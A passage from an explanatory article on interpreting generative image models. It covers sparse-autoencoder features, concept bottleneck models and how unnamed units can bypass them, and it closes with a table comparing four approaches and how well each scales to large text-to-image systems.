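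None of this shows that the features are unique. The theorem limits how many links each concept has, and a sparse autoencoder only approximates that condition by limiting how many features are active at once. The recovered graph also changed with the autoencoder's sparsity setting, from too dense to interpret at one extreme to too sparse to explain the cat's face at the other. A more direct test would be to train the autoencoders several times, or on images with known hidden factors, and check whether the same features returned.

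### Building the concepts into the model

Developers can build concepts into a model instead of searching for them in a finished one. A concept bottleneck generative model passes information through a layer in which certain units stand for named concepts, such as "smiling" or "beard". Developers usually train the model on images labeled with these concepts, adding a second objective to the ordinary one to make each named unit match its label. To change a picture, a user sets a unit to a new value, and the rest of the network completes the image.

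Kong, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this design makes interventions powerful, because the model has a control for each concept from the start. But the developer must choose the concepts in advance, so a user can't adjust one that the developer left out. The training images also need labels or some substitute for them.

The list of concepts also can't describe a whole picture. Ten yes-or-no concepts distinguish only 1,024 kinds of face, so the pictures would lose detail if all the information about a face had to pass through those ten units. Developers can add unnamed units to carry the rest, but these may also carry information about the named concepts. If the unnamed units already specify a beard, the rest of the network can draw one without using the "beard" unit. Setting that unit to "no" would then have little effect, even if it matched its label perfectly in training.

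Developers can penalise overlap between the named and unnamed units, but a simple penalty may miss it. Two unnamed units could specify a beard only in combination, as two words did for the side of a raised hand, so neither unit alone would correlate with the beard. More room for unnamed information should improve picture quality but also gives the network more ways to bypass the named layer. To find out whether a control works, an experimenter has to set it to each value with everything else fixed, then check the pictures for both the intended change and unwanted ones.

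### How far these results are from large systems

The four approaches make different kinds of prediction:

| Approach | What it predicts | Where the evidence is strongest | Main obstacle in large text-to-image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch formulas | The approximate picture for a given starting noise | Small convolutional models without prompts | Attention, text and huge training sets |
| Composition theory | Whether two conditions will both appear correctly | Simple scenes with objects in separate places | Words affect overlapping parts of the image |
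| Identifiability | Whether each hidden feature matches one true concept | Mathematical models that meet the assumptions | Nobody can verify the assumptions |
| Concept bottlenecks | Which attribute a control should change | Models trained with labelled concepts | Developers must build in the layer, and information can bypass it |

Only the patch formulas predict an individual picture in detail, but they need the training images, which the developers of many large models don't release. The formulas can also take more computation than running the network. When Shang and colleagues applied Kamb and Ganguli's formula to small images of celebrity faces, each denoising step took 37 seconds, or 1.3 seconds with their faster version. For now, such formulas are more useful for explaining a network's pictures than for saving computation.

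Composition theory predicts less about the picture but is easier to apply to an open model. An experimenter can run the first denoising step with each of two prompts and with no prompt, average a layer's activations over several seeds, and check whether the two prompts change them in separate directions. If they don't, the two concepts are not fully separate in that layer. If they do, the experimenter still has to generate pictures to find out whether the combination works.
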